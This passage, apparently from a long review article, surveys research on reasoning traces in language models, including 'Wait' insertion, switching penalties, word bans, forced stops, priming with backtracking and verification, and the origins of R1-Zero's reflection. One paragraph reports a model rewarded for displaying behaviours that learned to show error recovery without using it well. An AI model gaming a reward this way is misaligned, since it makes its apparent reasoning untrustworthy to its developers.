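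Adding "Wait" is more useful when a model actually stops too early. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) tested it on a 9-billion-parameter model that had lost accuracy after further fine-tuning. Adding "Wait" recovered 41% of the extra loss after one kind of fine-tuning and 6.5% after another. In models without this damage, it lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.5 points, and in one case by 9.3 points.

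### Penalizing changes of approach

Other researchers concluded from similar traces that models were reconsidering too much. In January 2025, Wang, Liu and colleagues studied QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. On AIME 2024, the models' incorrect responses were on average 225% longer than their correct ones and changed approach 418% more often. The researchers used the term "underthinking" for leaving a promising line of reasoning too early.

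Frequent switching could also mean that none of the model's approaches would have worked. To check, the researchers used a language model to divide each trace into separate lines of thought, and two distilled DeepSeek models to judge whether each one could lead to the correct answer. More than 70% of incorrect responses contained at least one that could. The judging models were given the correct answer, though, so they may have approved lines of thought that they would have rejected without it.

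An underthinking score measures how much of an incorrect response comes after the first promising thought:

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{T_i - P_i}{T_i}$$

$N$ is the number of incorrect responses, $T_i$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens, and $P_i$ is the number of tokens up to the end of its first promising thought. In one response by QwQ-32B-Preview, the first of 25 thoughts was promising and ended at token 411, but the model abandoned it and wrote about 7,270 more tokens before guessing. The response's score is (7,681 − 411)/7,681, or about 0.95. A response with no promising thought scores zero.

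The remedy was a penalty on words that introduce a new approach, such as "alternatively". The penalty changes the logit $z_{t,v}$, the raw score from which the model computes the probability of token $v$ at position $t$:

$$\hat{z}_{t,v} = \begin{cases} z_{t,v} - \alpha & \text{if } v \in \hat{V} \text{ and } t < \Psi + \beta \\ z_{t,v} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat{V}$ is the set of switching words, $\Psi$ is the position where the current thought began, $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty and $\beta$ is how long it lasts. The researchers chose $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 600$ using AIME problems from 2022 and 2023. At that strength, a switching word with a 50% chance of coming next drops to about 5%. The penalty ends after 600 tokens on the same thought.

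Averaged over 32 attempts per problem, the penalty raised QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 38.3% to 44.1%. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model improved from 61.4% to 64.1%. R1 improved from 73.8% to 74.8%, a gain small enough to be chance. A prompt asking R1 to complete every idea and not give up halfway slightly lowered its score, to 72.4%.

The experiment is stronger evidence than the 418% figure, because the researchers changed the switching and measured what happened. But larger reductions in switching didn't bring larger gains. On AIME 2024, R1 went from 13.8 switching words per response to 5.7 and improved least, while QwQ-32B-Preview went only from 16.1 to 13.9 and improved most. The penalty may have helped by preventing a few damaging switches, which an average count wouldn't show.

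### Banning "wait" altogether

If writing "wait" helps the model reason, banning the word should lower accuracy. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this with a method called NOWAIT in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. They listed 17 frequent words in QwQ-32B's traces, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and "again", and gave them such low logits that the model almost never chose them.

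On AIME 2024, QwQ-32B's traces became 16% shorter and its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 71.3%. On AIME 2025, its traces became 31% shorter and its accuracy rose from 66.7% to 68.0%. Qwen3-32B gained two points on AIME 2024 and lost about two on AIME 2025. These differences are small for tests of 30 problems, even averaged over five runs. The researchers also counted any trace that reached 32,768 tokens without finishing as wrong, which gave shorter traces an advantage unrelated to the quality of their reasoning.

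Some of the checking behavior remained after the words were banned. In one example, Qwen3-32B still discarded an invalid root and checked its solution against both original equations. Without the ban, it worked through essentially the same algebra five times. The experiment shows that these models can reason well without announcing each check, but it doesn't show that they can reason well without checking.

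Smaller models lost more accuracy. Qwen3's 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions, which Alibaba trained by distillation, dropped more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues attribute this to distillation, because a model that learned to reason by imitating traces may depend on their wording. That is plausible, but the distilled models were also smaller than the 32-billion-parameter model in the comparison, so size could explain some of the difference. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a model that reasons about images, also lost accuracy, falling from 34.8% to 27.5% on one visual benchmark as its responses became 60% shorter.

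Recent models still write "wait", sometimes sparingly. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3.8-27B wrote it 0.91 times per 1,000 tokens on MATH-500 and scored 96.4%, while DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model wrote it 3.25 times and scored 89.5%.

### Choosing when to intervene

The value of "wait" may depend on where it appears, which would help explain the mixed results. *Oops, Wait* (2026) classifies each "wait" by whether it comes before or after a sharp rise in the probability of the answer. Those before the rise usually extend or reconsider the reasoning, and those after it mostly double-check or restate a result.

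Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Scaling*, tested DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model on 200 problems from MATH-500. Extending the reasoning at words like "wait" improved accuracy if the model had not yet reached the correct answer, and reduced it if it had. This could explain why adding "Wait" can lead a model to correct a wrong count of letters but also to abandon a correct answer. Software would need some way of judging the answer to distinguish between these cases.

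Their system, Think-with-Me, pauses the model at such words and asks a person or another language model whether the reasoning is sound and complete. The system adds this feedback to the trace, instructing the model to continue, correct itself or stop. The researchers then trained the model with GRPO to act on the feedback, so an observation about traces led first to an intervention and then to training. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the system scored 7.19 points above QwQ-32B on AIME 2024, and its traces were 81% shorter. That limit puts QwQ-32B at a disadvantage, because its traces on the same test averaged about 14,000 tokens in the NOWAIT experiments.

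Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a similar idea against underthinking in *SmartSwitch*. They argued that penalizing every switch of approach also discourages a model from leaving a bad one. Their software detects words like "alternatively", then has a process reward model (a model trained to score reasoning steps) rate the thought just abandoned. If the rating exceeds 0.70, the software deletes the switch, inserts a prompt that begins "Wait, this seems like a promising idea", and lets the model continue. It does this at most three times per problem.

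On AIME 2024, the reported score of DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 28.9% to 40.0%, compared with 31.3% under the switching penalty. QwQ-32B's score rose from 79.5% to 86.7%. Choosing which switches to intervene at seems essential, because intervening at every switch lowered the smaller model's score on AIME 2025 from 20.0% to 18.9%.

But the gains depend on setting the threshold very precisely. At 0.69 or 0.71, QwQ-32B scored 73.3%, well below its score without SmartSwitch. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 76.7% at 0.70 but 63.3% at 0.69 and 0.71, against 72.6% without SmartSwitch. Changing the threshold by 0.01 should affect few decisions, so a 13-point drop is hard to explain. The SmartSwitch scores on AIME also all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 30, which is very unlikely if they are averages over 32 responses, as the paper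 describes. Until someone repeats the experiment, the gains are weak evidence that SmartSwitch works.

### Forced stops in deployed models

Budget forcing can also end reasoning early, and developers have made more practical use of this than of adding "Wait". Asking a model to be brief is often not enough. Marjanović and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 budgets from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens in the prompt and told it to take them very seriously, but the model didn't keep to them.

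Alibaba's Qwen3 models, released in 2025, let users set a thinking budget, which limits the length of the reasoning. When the trace reaches the limit, the software stops it, inserts a sentence that begins "Considering the limited time by the user, I have to give the solution", and closes the reasoning so that the model writes its answer (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). Alibaba had fine-tuned Qwen3 on some examples with full reasoning and others with none. The model could also answer from incomplete reasoning, although Alibaba had never explicitly trained it to. Researchers have since used the feature to vary reasoning length in experiments. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) stops Qwen3 models' reasoning after 64 to 2,048 tokens, using Alibaba's sentence, to study how reasoning changes their reading of words like "some" and "or".

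Some small models need a forced stop to be usable. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the 4-billion-parameter thinking versions of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 sometimes kept reasoning and never answered. The evaluators used a feature of vLLM, a program for running language models, to end the reasoning after about 32,000 tokens.

Forcing a model to stop reasoning can recover answers it has nearly reached. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-4B ran out of tokens on 96% of GPQA Diamond questions. When Zavidnyi and colleagues ended the reasoning and gave the model a short space to answer, accuracy rose by 56.2 points. Blind guessing among the four options would account for less than half of that gain, so the rest must have come from reasoning already in the trace. On AIME, where guessing is useless and solutions are long, the gain was only 8.9 points.

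Stopping early can still lower success rates on tasks that need sustained reasoning. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested Qwen-3.8-Flash on a task in which teams with different information must coordinate their actions. The model succeeded in 20.4% of episodes without thinking, 30.6% with thinking capped at 4,096 tokens, and 59.7% with no cap. Compared with no thinking, capped thinking reduced the number of episodes that ran out of time from 75 to 41, out of 216, but the number that failed because of wrong actions rose from 97 to 109.

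## January to March 2025: priming models with chosen behaviors before reinforcement learning

Appending "Wait" makes a model continue, but what it writes next depends on its existing behaviors. Priming changes those behaviors by briefly fine-tuning the model on traces that show chosen ones before reinforcement learning starts. In early 2025, Moonshot AI used priming to build a commercial model, and a Stanford-led group used it to test whether the chosen behaviors cause improvement.

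### Kimi k1.5's warm-up set

To prepare Kimi k1.5 for reinforcement learning, Moonshot's researchers fine-tuned it on a small set of long, verified solutions to text and image problems, which they generated by prompting. According to *Kimi k1.5* (2025), they wanted the solutions to show planning (laying out the steps in advance), evaluation (assessing intermediate steps), reflection (reconsidering an approach) and exploration (trying alternatives). Moonshot began with this list of behaviors, whereas DeepSeek made R1's cold-start data from traces that R1-Zero had already written. Moonshot's researchers found that the fine-tuned model gave more detailed and coherent responses, but they didn't separate the effect of the four behaviors from that of training on long, correct solutions.

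The list came from an idea about search. A conventional planning program builds a tree of partial solutions, uses a second model to rate them, and expands the most promising. Moonshot's researchers reasoned that text can hold both the partial solutions and the ratings, so a single model could search in one long trace. Stream of Search had already done something similar for small arithmetic puzzles.

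Moonshot also argued against using a value function, the reward-predicting network that GRPO drops. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving a problem and then makes an error that cuts the chance to 30%. A perfect value function's prediction would fall accordingly, and the update would make the error less likely. Moonshot's researchers thought this would discourage useful trial and error. If the model noticed the error and recovered, they wanted it to learn from the whole trace, including the error. They therefore gave every token in a response the same weight, as GRPO does. Moonshot's weight was the response's reward minus the average reward for that problem, so an error in a correct response got as much credit as the recovery.

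But a perfect value function would also give extra credit to the steps that recover from a mistake, because they raise the chance of success. It could teach the model to recover while discouraging the original mistake. Moonshot offered its argument only as a hypothesis. Gandhi and colleagues later trained models with PPO, which uses a value function, and backtracking still became more common.

Rewarding every step of a successful trace makes sense only if success usually reflects sound reasoning. Moonshot therefore excluded multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions, along with any question a model could guess correctly within eight attempts without reasoning. Later in training, it also added a length penalty because responses were growing much longer.

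### Two models and one game

Gandhi and colleagues started from a puzzling difference between two base models of about the same size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. They trained both on Countdown for 250 steps, with four rollouts per puzzle. A correct answer earned 1 point and a correct format 0.1. Both models began with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy climbed. By the end, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

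In one of their puzzles, the player has to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. A tempting first attempt is 25 + 3 + 4 = 32, but this leaves the 30 unused. The table lists the phrases Gandhi and colleagues use to illustrate their four behaviors and shows how each behavior could help with this puzzle.

| Behavior | Sample phrase | Use in this puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | "Let's verify this result by..." | Notice that 25 + 3 + 4 leaves out the 30 |
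| Backtracking | "This approach won't work because..." | Drop that sum and try something else |
| Backward chaining | "To reach the target of 75, we need a number divisible by..." | 32 is 8 × 4, so the other three numbers must make 8 |
| Subgoal setting | "To solve this, we first need to..." | Make 8 from 25, 30 and 3 |

The solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The behaviors can overlap, as they do here, where working backward from 32 produces the subgoal of making 8. The researchers chose these behaviors because they depart from linear reasoning and are easy to recognize in text.

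The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini how many distinct times the four behaviors occurred in each trace, with a separate question for each behavior. The questions included examples, such as "This sequence results in 1, which is not equal to 22" for verification. The researchers then averaged the counts over the traces. Like a raw keyword count, this average tends to rise with response length.

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B showed all four behaviors more often than Llama-3.2-3B. It also surpassed Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than 20 times larger and rarely backtracked. As Qwen improved during training, its verification and backtracking increased, while Llama showed little of either throughout. This suggested that Llama had few useful behaviors for reinforcement learning to strengthen, but Qwen and Llama also differ in their pretraining data and in many other ways. The researchers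 therefore tried giving Llama the behaviors directly.

### What priming changed

The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to solve 1,200 Countdown puzzles in each of five styles. One style used only backtracking, three combined backtracking with one other behavior (verification, subgoal setting or backward chaining), and the last used all four. They told Claude not to use any behavior outside the assigned style. For each style, they fine-tuned each base model on 1,000 of the solutions and then ran the same reinforcement learning as before.

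Both models improved substantially with these datasets, and primed Llama matched or exceeded the original Qwen. Two control datasets had no such effect. One contained empty reasoning, and the other contained placeholder tokens matched in length to the all-behaviors traces. Llama still reached only about 30–35% after training on either. The empty traces also harmed Qwen, which stopped using the behaviors it had started with.

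Another dataset contained all four behaviors but only incorrect solutions, and Llama primed on it did as well as Llama primed on correct solutions. This result supports the decision by s1's developers to keep incorrect solutions in their training data. A failed Countdown solution can still contain many correct sums and sensible decisions to abandon them. Gandhi's primed models also went through reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, whereas s1 had no later training stage to correct what it had learned.

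When a model was primed with all four behaviors, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. But when the researchers primed a model with only backtracking and one of the weakened behaviors, that behavior persisted, so neither can have been very harmful in itself. Perhaps they added less once a model could also verify its results, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

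### How strong is the causal claim?

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the behaviors help cause improvement through reinforcement learning. Their evidence is stronger than a correlation because they changed the behaviors and measured the results. The placeholder control also shows that longer output alone doesn't explain the gains.

The comparison with placeholders still leaves other explanations open, because Claude's solutions contained real arithmetic and demonstrated how to play Countdown, while the placeholders did neither. Ordinary worked solutions without any of the four behaviors would have been a better control. All five styles included backtracking, so the experiment can't show whether verification, subgoal setting or backward chaining would have helped on its own.

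The main evidence comes from two 3-billion-parameter models and a single game, Countdown. Gandhi and colleagues chose it because it requires little mathematical knowledge. Success in the game depends heavily on trying combinations and discarding the ones that fail, while other problems depend more on knowing a theorem or understanding the question. The researchers acknowledge that the useful behaviors probably vary by task.

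Learning to play Countdown generalizes to longer puzzles. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on puzzles with three or four numbers solved nearly 70% of five-number puzzles in at least one of 32 attempts. Transfer to other tasks is much less reliable. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reinforcement learning on Countdown raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score on the game from 0.4% to 47.9%, but its score on logic puzzles about who lives in which house fell from 25.4% to 14.3%.

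### How much backtracking helps

Cai and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the missing control. They wrote programs that solve puzzles by search and print the solution with a chosen number of backtracks, which could be zero. A trace with one backtrack takes one wrong turn, then returns to the last valid step and continues to the solution. The researchers primed three models on these traces and then trained them with reinforcement learning on Countdown, Sudoku and ARC-1D, a task that requires inferring the rule that transforms one row of numbers into another.

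| Task and model | 0 backtracks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-1D, Qwen2.5-3B | 90.1% | 86.9% | 86.1% | 84.8% | – | – |
| ARC-1D, Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1% | 92.1% | 89.3% | 91.4% | – | – |
| ARC-1D, Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5% | 85.3% | 87.2% | 82.6% | – | – |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B | 38.9% | 69.7% | 60.8% | 32.4% | – | – |
| Countdown, Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 59.4% | 57.7% | 31.4% | – | – |
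| Countdown, Llama-3.2-3B | 37.6% | 63.0% | 48.2% | 44.4% | – | – |
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-3B | 14.4% | 0.0% | – | – | 28.9% | 0.0% |
| Sudoku, Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 20.8% | – | – | 32.1% | 28.0% |
| Sudoku, Llama-3.2-3B | 9.6% | 23.4% | – | – | 25.2% | 26.9% |

The Countdown results support Gandhi's conclusion. Qwen2.5-3B scored 38.9% after priming on direct, correct solutions, 47.9% with no priming, and much higher after priming on traces with one backtrack. Output length doesn't explain this either. The model's output averaged about 800 tokens after priming with one backtrack and 750 with three, but its score with three was less than half as high. Qwen3.5-2B, a newer model, also did best with one backtrack, scoring 47.6% compared with 35.2% for none.

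The kind of backtracking may matter as well as the amount. Without priming, Qwen2.5-3B often restarted the whole calculation after a failed attempt at Countdown. In one trace, it tried to make 194 from 14, 17, 2, 45 and 8, and repeated a sequence of additions to 98 that it had already ruled out. The synthetic traces instead show how to return to a particular step and keep the work before it.

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder tasks need more backtracking. That fits their results, but they tested only three tasks, and some of the scores are erratic. On Sudoku, the smaller Qwen model succeeded after priming with five backtracks but failed completely with one or ten. On Countdown, the smaller model outscored the one more than twice its size. The researchers also describe some of the training as unstable.

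Backtracking contributed little to the large gain on ARC-1D. Qwen2.5-3B reached 23.4% with reinforcement learning alone and 90.1% when it was first primed on traces without any backtracks. The traces applied hand-written rules for transforming the rows, so the model learned how to do the task as well as a style of reasoning. Priming data can always teach the task in this way, so it is risky to attribute a gain to the behavior the researchers had in mind.

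The same problem affects a small test on MATH. Priming on solutions with one backtrack raised Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct's score to 25.7%, compared with 20.8% for priming on the dataset's own solutions. But a much stronger model had created the backtracking solutions by rewriting the dataset's to include an error and a recovery, so the higher score may partly reflect that model's clearer explanations.

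Instead of backtracking, a model can use the simpler strategy of making several separate attempts at a problem. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) compared the two strategies in small models trained from scratch on Countdown and Sudoku, and found that the better choice depended on the task, the size of the model and the training method. Models that could backtrack gained more from reinforcement learning, and some learned new, efficient strategies from it.

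### Structure, content and keywords

A month before Gandhi's paper, *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) investigated what a larger model learns from reasoning traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, with no reinforcement learning afterward, raised its score on AIME 2024 from 16.7% to 56.7%.

To find out which features of a trace mattered, they took 4,618 correct math traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, damaged them in different ways, and trained a separate copy of the model on each version. The table shows average accuracy over four math benchmarks.

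| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All reasoning keywords removed | 63.0% |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, leaving the written solution | 49.5% |
| All reasoning steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% |

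The model's performance held up when its training data contained many false statements, such as "1+1=3", but fell when the reasoning was out of order or the digits were fully randomized. Removing words like "wait" lowered its score by only 3.3 points, which agrees with the later finding that QwQ-32B could reason about as well when software banned such words.

Training on the shuffled traces showed that a model can easily learn to look reflective, which makes keyword counts a misleading measure of reflection. This model wrote long responses with even more reasoning keywords than the one trained on intact traces, but its accuracy fell to roughly where it had started. More than 92% of its responses opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

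Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters much more than the content of its individual steps. They have good evidence that order matters, but this doesn't show that reflection does, because even a proof with no second thoughts becomes nonsense when its lines are shuffled. The best evidence for reflection is that training on the long traces raised the model's AIME score to 40.0%, while training on short solutions from an existing dataset lowered it to 13.3%. However, the short solutions differed from the long traces in source as well as in reflection. The averages across benchmarks also give AIME's 30 problems the same weight as MATH-500's 500, so differences of two or three points mean little.

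Cai and colleagues also disrupted their data by attaching each intact trace to the wrong puzzle. Reinforcement learning then produced almost no improvement in the models primed on this data. In one example, the model writes "Wait, this doesn't lead to the correct solution", returns to an earlier step, says that its new result matches the problem, and gives a final expression that it never calculated. Models primed on incorrect traces for the right puzzle did much better, and their gains generally followed the same pattern as those of models primed on correct traces. Priming therefore seems to work even when the traces contain mistakes, as long as they address the right puzzle.

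### Adding the behaviors earlier in training

Priming on Countdown solutions could produce habits that work only for Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues tried to teach the behaviors through more general mathematical text. They used Qwen-2.5-32B to examine 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical web pages. Published mathematics usually presents the argument that worked, and they found that verification and backtracking were rare in both collections.

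They then built two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each from OpenWebMath, one from documents that showed the behaviors and one from documents that showed very little of them. They used Qwen-2.5-32B to rewrite both as questions, thoughts and answers. Under reinforcement learning on Countdown, Llama-3.2-3B improved as much as Qwen after further pretraining on the first set, but only a little after further pretraining on the second.

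This control is much better than the placeholders because both sets contained real mathematics in the same format, rewritten by the same model. But the behaviors in the first set didn't come entirely from the web, since the researchers told Qwen to include them when rewriting those documents and gave no such instruction for the control. Llama may therefore have learned partly from the behaviors of a larger Qwen model. The experiment used broader training data, but the final test was still Countdown, so it doesn't show that the benefit extends to other problems.

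In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested a much larger intervention on Llama and measured the results on general mathematics. They used mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training of a model. This work also began with a pattern in the models' output. During reinforcement learning, Llama-3.2-3B tended to give a boxed answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit, while Qwen2.5-3B's responses grew steadily longer and stayed coherent.

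The quality of the mathematical text made a large difference. Mid-training on 20 billion tokens from a carefully refined collection led to significant gains in reinforcement learning, while the same amount from FineMath-4plus, a filtered version of FineMath, brought only marginal gains and did not stop the repetition. Adding long reasoning traces helped further but made training unstable, with sudden jumps in length and drops in accuracy. The researchers stabilized training by changing the prompt and raising the length limit in stages from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens.

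Versions of the model trained on 70 billion and 100 billion tokens scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the 100-billion-token version gained more from it. A base model's benchmark score can therefore be a poor guide to how much reinforcement learning will improve it.

The researchers trained the final models on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, followed by 20 billion tokens with long traces, short solutions or a mixture. After reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter model trained on long traces matched Qwen2.5-3B. The models trained on short solutions and on the mixture scored only slightly lower, mainly on harder benchmarks. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on long traces did slightly worse than the others.

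These results suggest that Llama lacked more than the right habits. If habits were all it lacked, the model trained on short solutions should have remained far behind. Much of Llama's disadvantage in general mathematics probably came from having learned less mathematics, or from having trained on worse text. This difference doesn't show up in Countdown, which requires only arithmetic. That may be why 8.3 million tokens were enough for Gandhi's experiment, while the OctoThinker models needed about 26,000 times as many.

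Developers of open models have since adopted both approaches. The Allen Institute for AI mid-trained Olmo 3 on synthetic tasks designed to exercise seven capabilities, including backtracking, backward chaining and self-awareness. *Olmo 3* (2025) cites Gandhi's work as one reason for this choice. In some of the tasks, the model has to reconstruct a math problem from its answer or debug a program. The mid-training data also included high-quality web pages and documents, so Olmo 3's overall performance can't show how much these tasks contributed.

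### Priming models that search the web

A model that answers questions by searching the web needs different habits from one that backtracks through sums in Countdown. In *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them*, Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025) looked for these habits by comparing attempts at 500 questions that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B answered incorrectly. Language models analyzed the differences and identified four behaviors: checking information across sources, judging which sources are authoritative, adapting the search to earlier results, and recovering from errors. This method could easily pick up traits of the stronger model that are unrelated to its success, so the researchers tested the behaviors by priming models with them.

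The researchers selected Gemini attempts that showed all four behaviors, fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on them, and then applied reinforcement learning. The model averaged 22.3% on three web benchmarks, compared with 13.9% for reinforcement learning alone. Priming on randomly chosen Gemini attempts reached 18.4%, and priming on correct attempts reached 20.0%. More than half of the gain over reinforcement learning alone therefore came from imitating Gemini, even without selecting for the behaviors. Selecting for them added a few points, but the selected attempts were also longer, averaging 6.8 steps compared with 3.9 for the correct attempts, so some of the benefit may have come from more persistent searching.

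The experiment did reproduce Gandhi's result on incorrect solutions. Jin and colleagues primed two models only on attempts that showed the behaviors, using attempts with wrong answers for one and attempts with correct answers for the other. Before reinforcement learning, the model primed on wrong answers scored 9.3% and the other scored 11.3%. Afterward, they scored 23.5% and 23.6%.

The researchers also tried skipping the priming and rewarding the behaviors directly, adding 0.1 to the reward for each of the four behaviors that appeared in an attempt. Error recovery rose from 39.7% of attempts to 86.5%, but the score on GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions for AI assistants, reached only 7.8%, compared with 16.3% under the ordinary reward. The model had probably learned to display the behaviors without using them well. Under the ordinary reward, error recovery fell to 11.2% even as the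 model answered more questions correctly, so frequent error recovery wasn't necessary for improvement.

Reinforcement learning has also brought out reflective behavior on another task without this kind of priming. *PersRM-R1* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge which of two responses better matches a user's personal style. The researchers found all four of Gandhi's behaviors after reinforcement learning, but only subgoal setting after fine-tuning alone. In one example of backtracking, the model reverses its judgment of a response because the tone is too formal. The paper doesn't test whether the behaviors make the judgments more accurate.

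### Later catalogs of behavior

Gandhi's four categories quickly became a common way to describe training. *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) counts the four behaviors in Qwen and Llama models trained with different prompts. *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026) tracks backtracking, verification and subgoal setting, but replaces backward chaining with enumeration. It reports the share of responses that show each behavior instead of the average count, so a response that checks its answer ten times counts the same as one that checks it once.

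*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) defines the behaviors more strictly. It divides a trace into steps and has a labeling model assign each step exactly one category. A step counts as verification only if it checks a result the model has already computed, and as backtracking only if it reverses course. Moving on to the next calculation doesn't qualify. These rules should prevent mistakes like GPT-4o-mini's labeling of an ordinary search through successive numbers as reflection.

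Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, built a far larger catalog of 28 elements from cognitive science and applied it to 192,000 traces from 18 models and 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud. The models showed nearly every element, but the elements predicted correct answers less well in models than in people. The models tended to start building a solution before working out what the problem involved. Successful reasoning, in both models and people, more often began with the relevant features and constraints.

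The researchers used these patterns to write instructions for models to follow while answering. Given a dilemma, for example, the model would first identify the conflicting values, then list possible resolutions and consider the consequences of each. The strongest models gained 9.7 percentage points on loosely defined problems, but weaker models lost accuracy. By this point, most models already had the behaviors that Llama-3.2-3B had lacked, and using them at the right time had become the harder problem.

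Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) challenge Gandhi's account most directly, in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*. They catalog two forms of planning (subgoal setting and summarization) and four forms of self-reflection (verification, backtracking, backward chaining and anticipation). They estimated how much each behavior had contributed on math and science problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Base could solve only after reinforcement learning, and found that self-reflection contributed very little.

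This is nearly the reverse of the Countdown result, where reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened subgoal setting. The difference could come from the tasks, since planning helps more in a long science problem than in a game of combining four numbers. The methods also differ. Gandhi and colleagues added behaviors and measured the effect, while Zhang and colleagues judged how important behaviors were in finished traces, which is weaker evidence about causes.

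Zhang and colleagues then tested whether outside criticism could help where the model's own reflection had failed. After reinforcement learning, the model still failed all four attempts at about 29% of its training questions. It solved 7% of these when told only that its solution was wrong and asked to revise it, and 55% when given a step-by-step critique written by a model. The model could often fix a solution once the error was pointed out, which suggests that its own checks failed mainly at finding mistakes. The researchers' training method, Critique-GRPO, adds revisions guided by such critiques to the rollouts that the model learns from. It raised Qwen3-8B's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks by about 4.5 points over GRPO.

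## From March 2025: was the reflection new, and did it help?

The priming experiments showed that base models differ in the behaviors they start with. This cast doubt on the usual explanation that reinforcement learning had produced R1-Zero's reflection. If DeepSeek-V3-Base already reflected, training might only have made an existing behavior more noticeable.

### Reflection before any reinforcement learning

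Within days of R1-Zero's release, several groups had applied the same kind of training to much smaller models and reported aha moments. In a pilot study published in February, *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for those moments in base models, before any such training. They gave 500 MATH questions to models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-Math, Rho-Math and Llama families. They sampled eight responses to each question at each of ten temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is), for a total of 40,000 responses per model. Then they searched for phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again". Every model they list except Llama-3.1-8B produced such phrases.

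Much of this reflection did not help. The researchers read responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that the model sometimes confirmed a correct answer or fixed a wrong one. In other responses, it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, or kept reconsidering and never answered. They also counted reflective phrases in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and found most of them in wrong responses. This is weak evidence against reflection, because the model scored only 33% on MATH-500 with the same prompt format, so phrases distributed at random would also have appeared mostly in wrong responses.

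The pilot study didn't include DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that became R1-Zero. The same group tested it in March in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They ran V3-Base on 500 MATH questions with R1-Zero's prompt, and counted a question as reflective if both the keyword list and GPT-4o-mini found reflection in its responses. A fair number of questions qualified. In one response, about Pascal's triangle, V3-Base interrupts a calculation with "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." The stage direction resembles internet forum writing, which is probably where a model would pick up the habit. However, a question counted if only one of its eight responses was reflective, so the measure gives little indication of how often V3-Base reflects.

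R1-Zero reflected more often than V3-Base, so the researchers tested whether its reflective responses were more accurate. They took the questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the responses with reflection to those without. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate.

Comparing responses to the same question is a good design, because otherwise hard questions would make reflection look harmful. But a model may reflect mainly when an attempt is going badly, in which case reflection could have helped even if reflective responses were only as accurate as the others. Also, if the researchers detected reflection the same way they had in the base models, their keyword list left out "wait", so some responses counted as unreflective may have contained R1-Zero's best-known form of reflection.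 The result shows that reflection is a poor sign of a correct answer, but not that the same responses would have been as good without it.

### How GRPO can lengthen wrong answers

People had also taken the growing length of R1-Zero's responses as a sign of deeper reasoning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* offers a less flattering explanation. Leaving out the cap on the size of updates and the term that keeps the model near its reference copy, the original GRPO objective is

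$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{A_i}{L_i}\sum_{t}\rho_{i,t}$$

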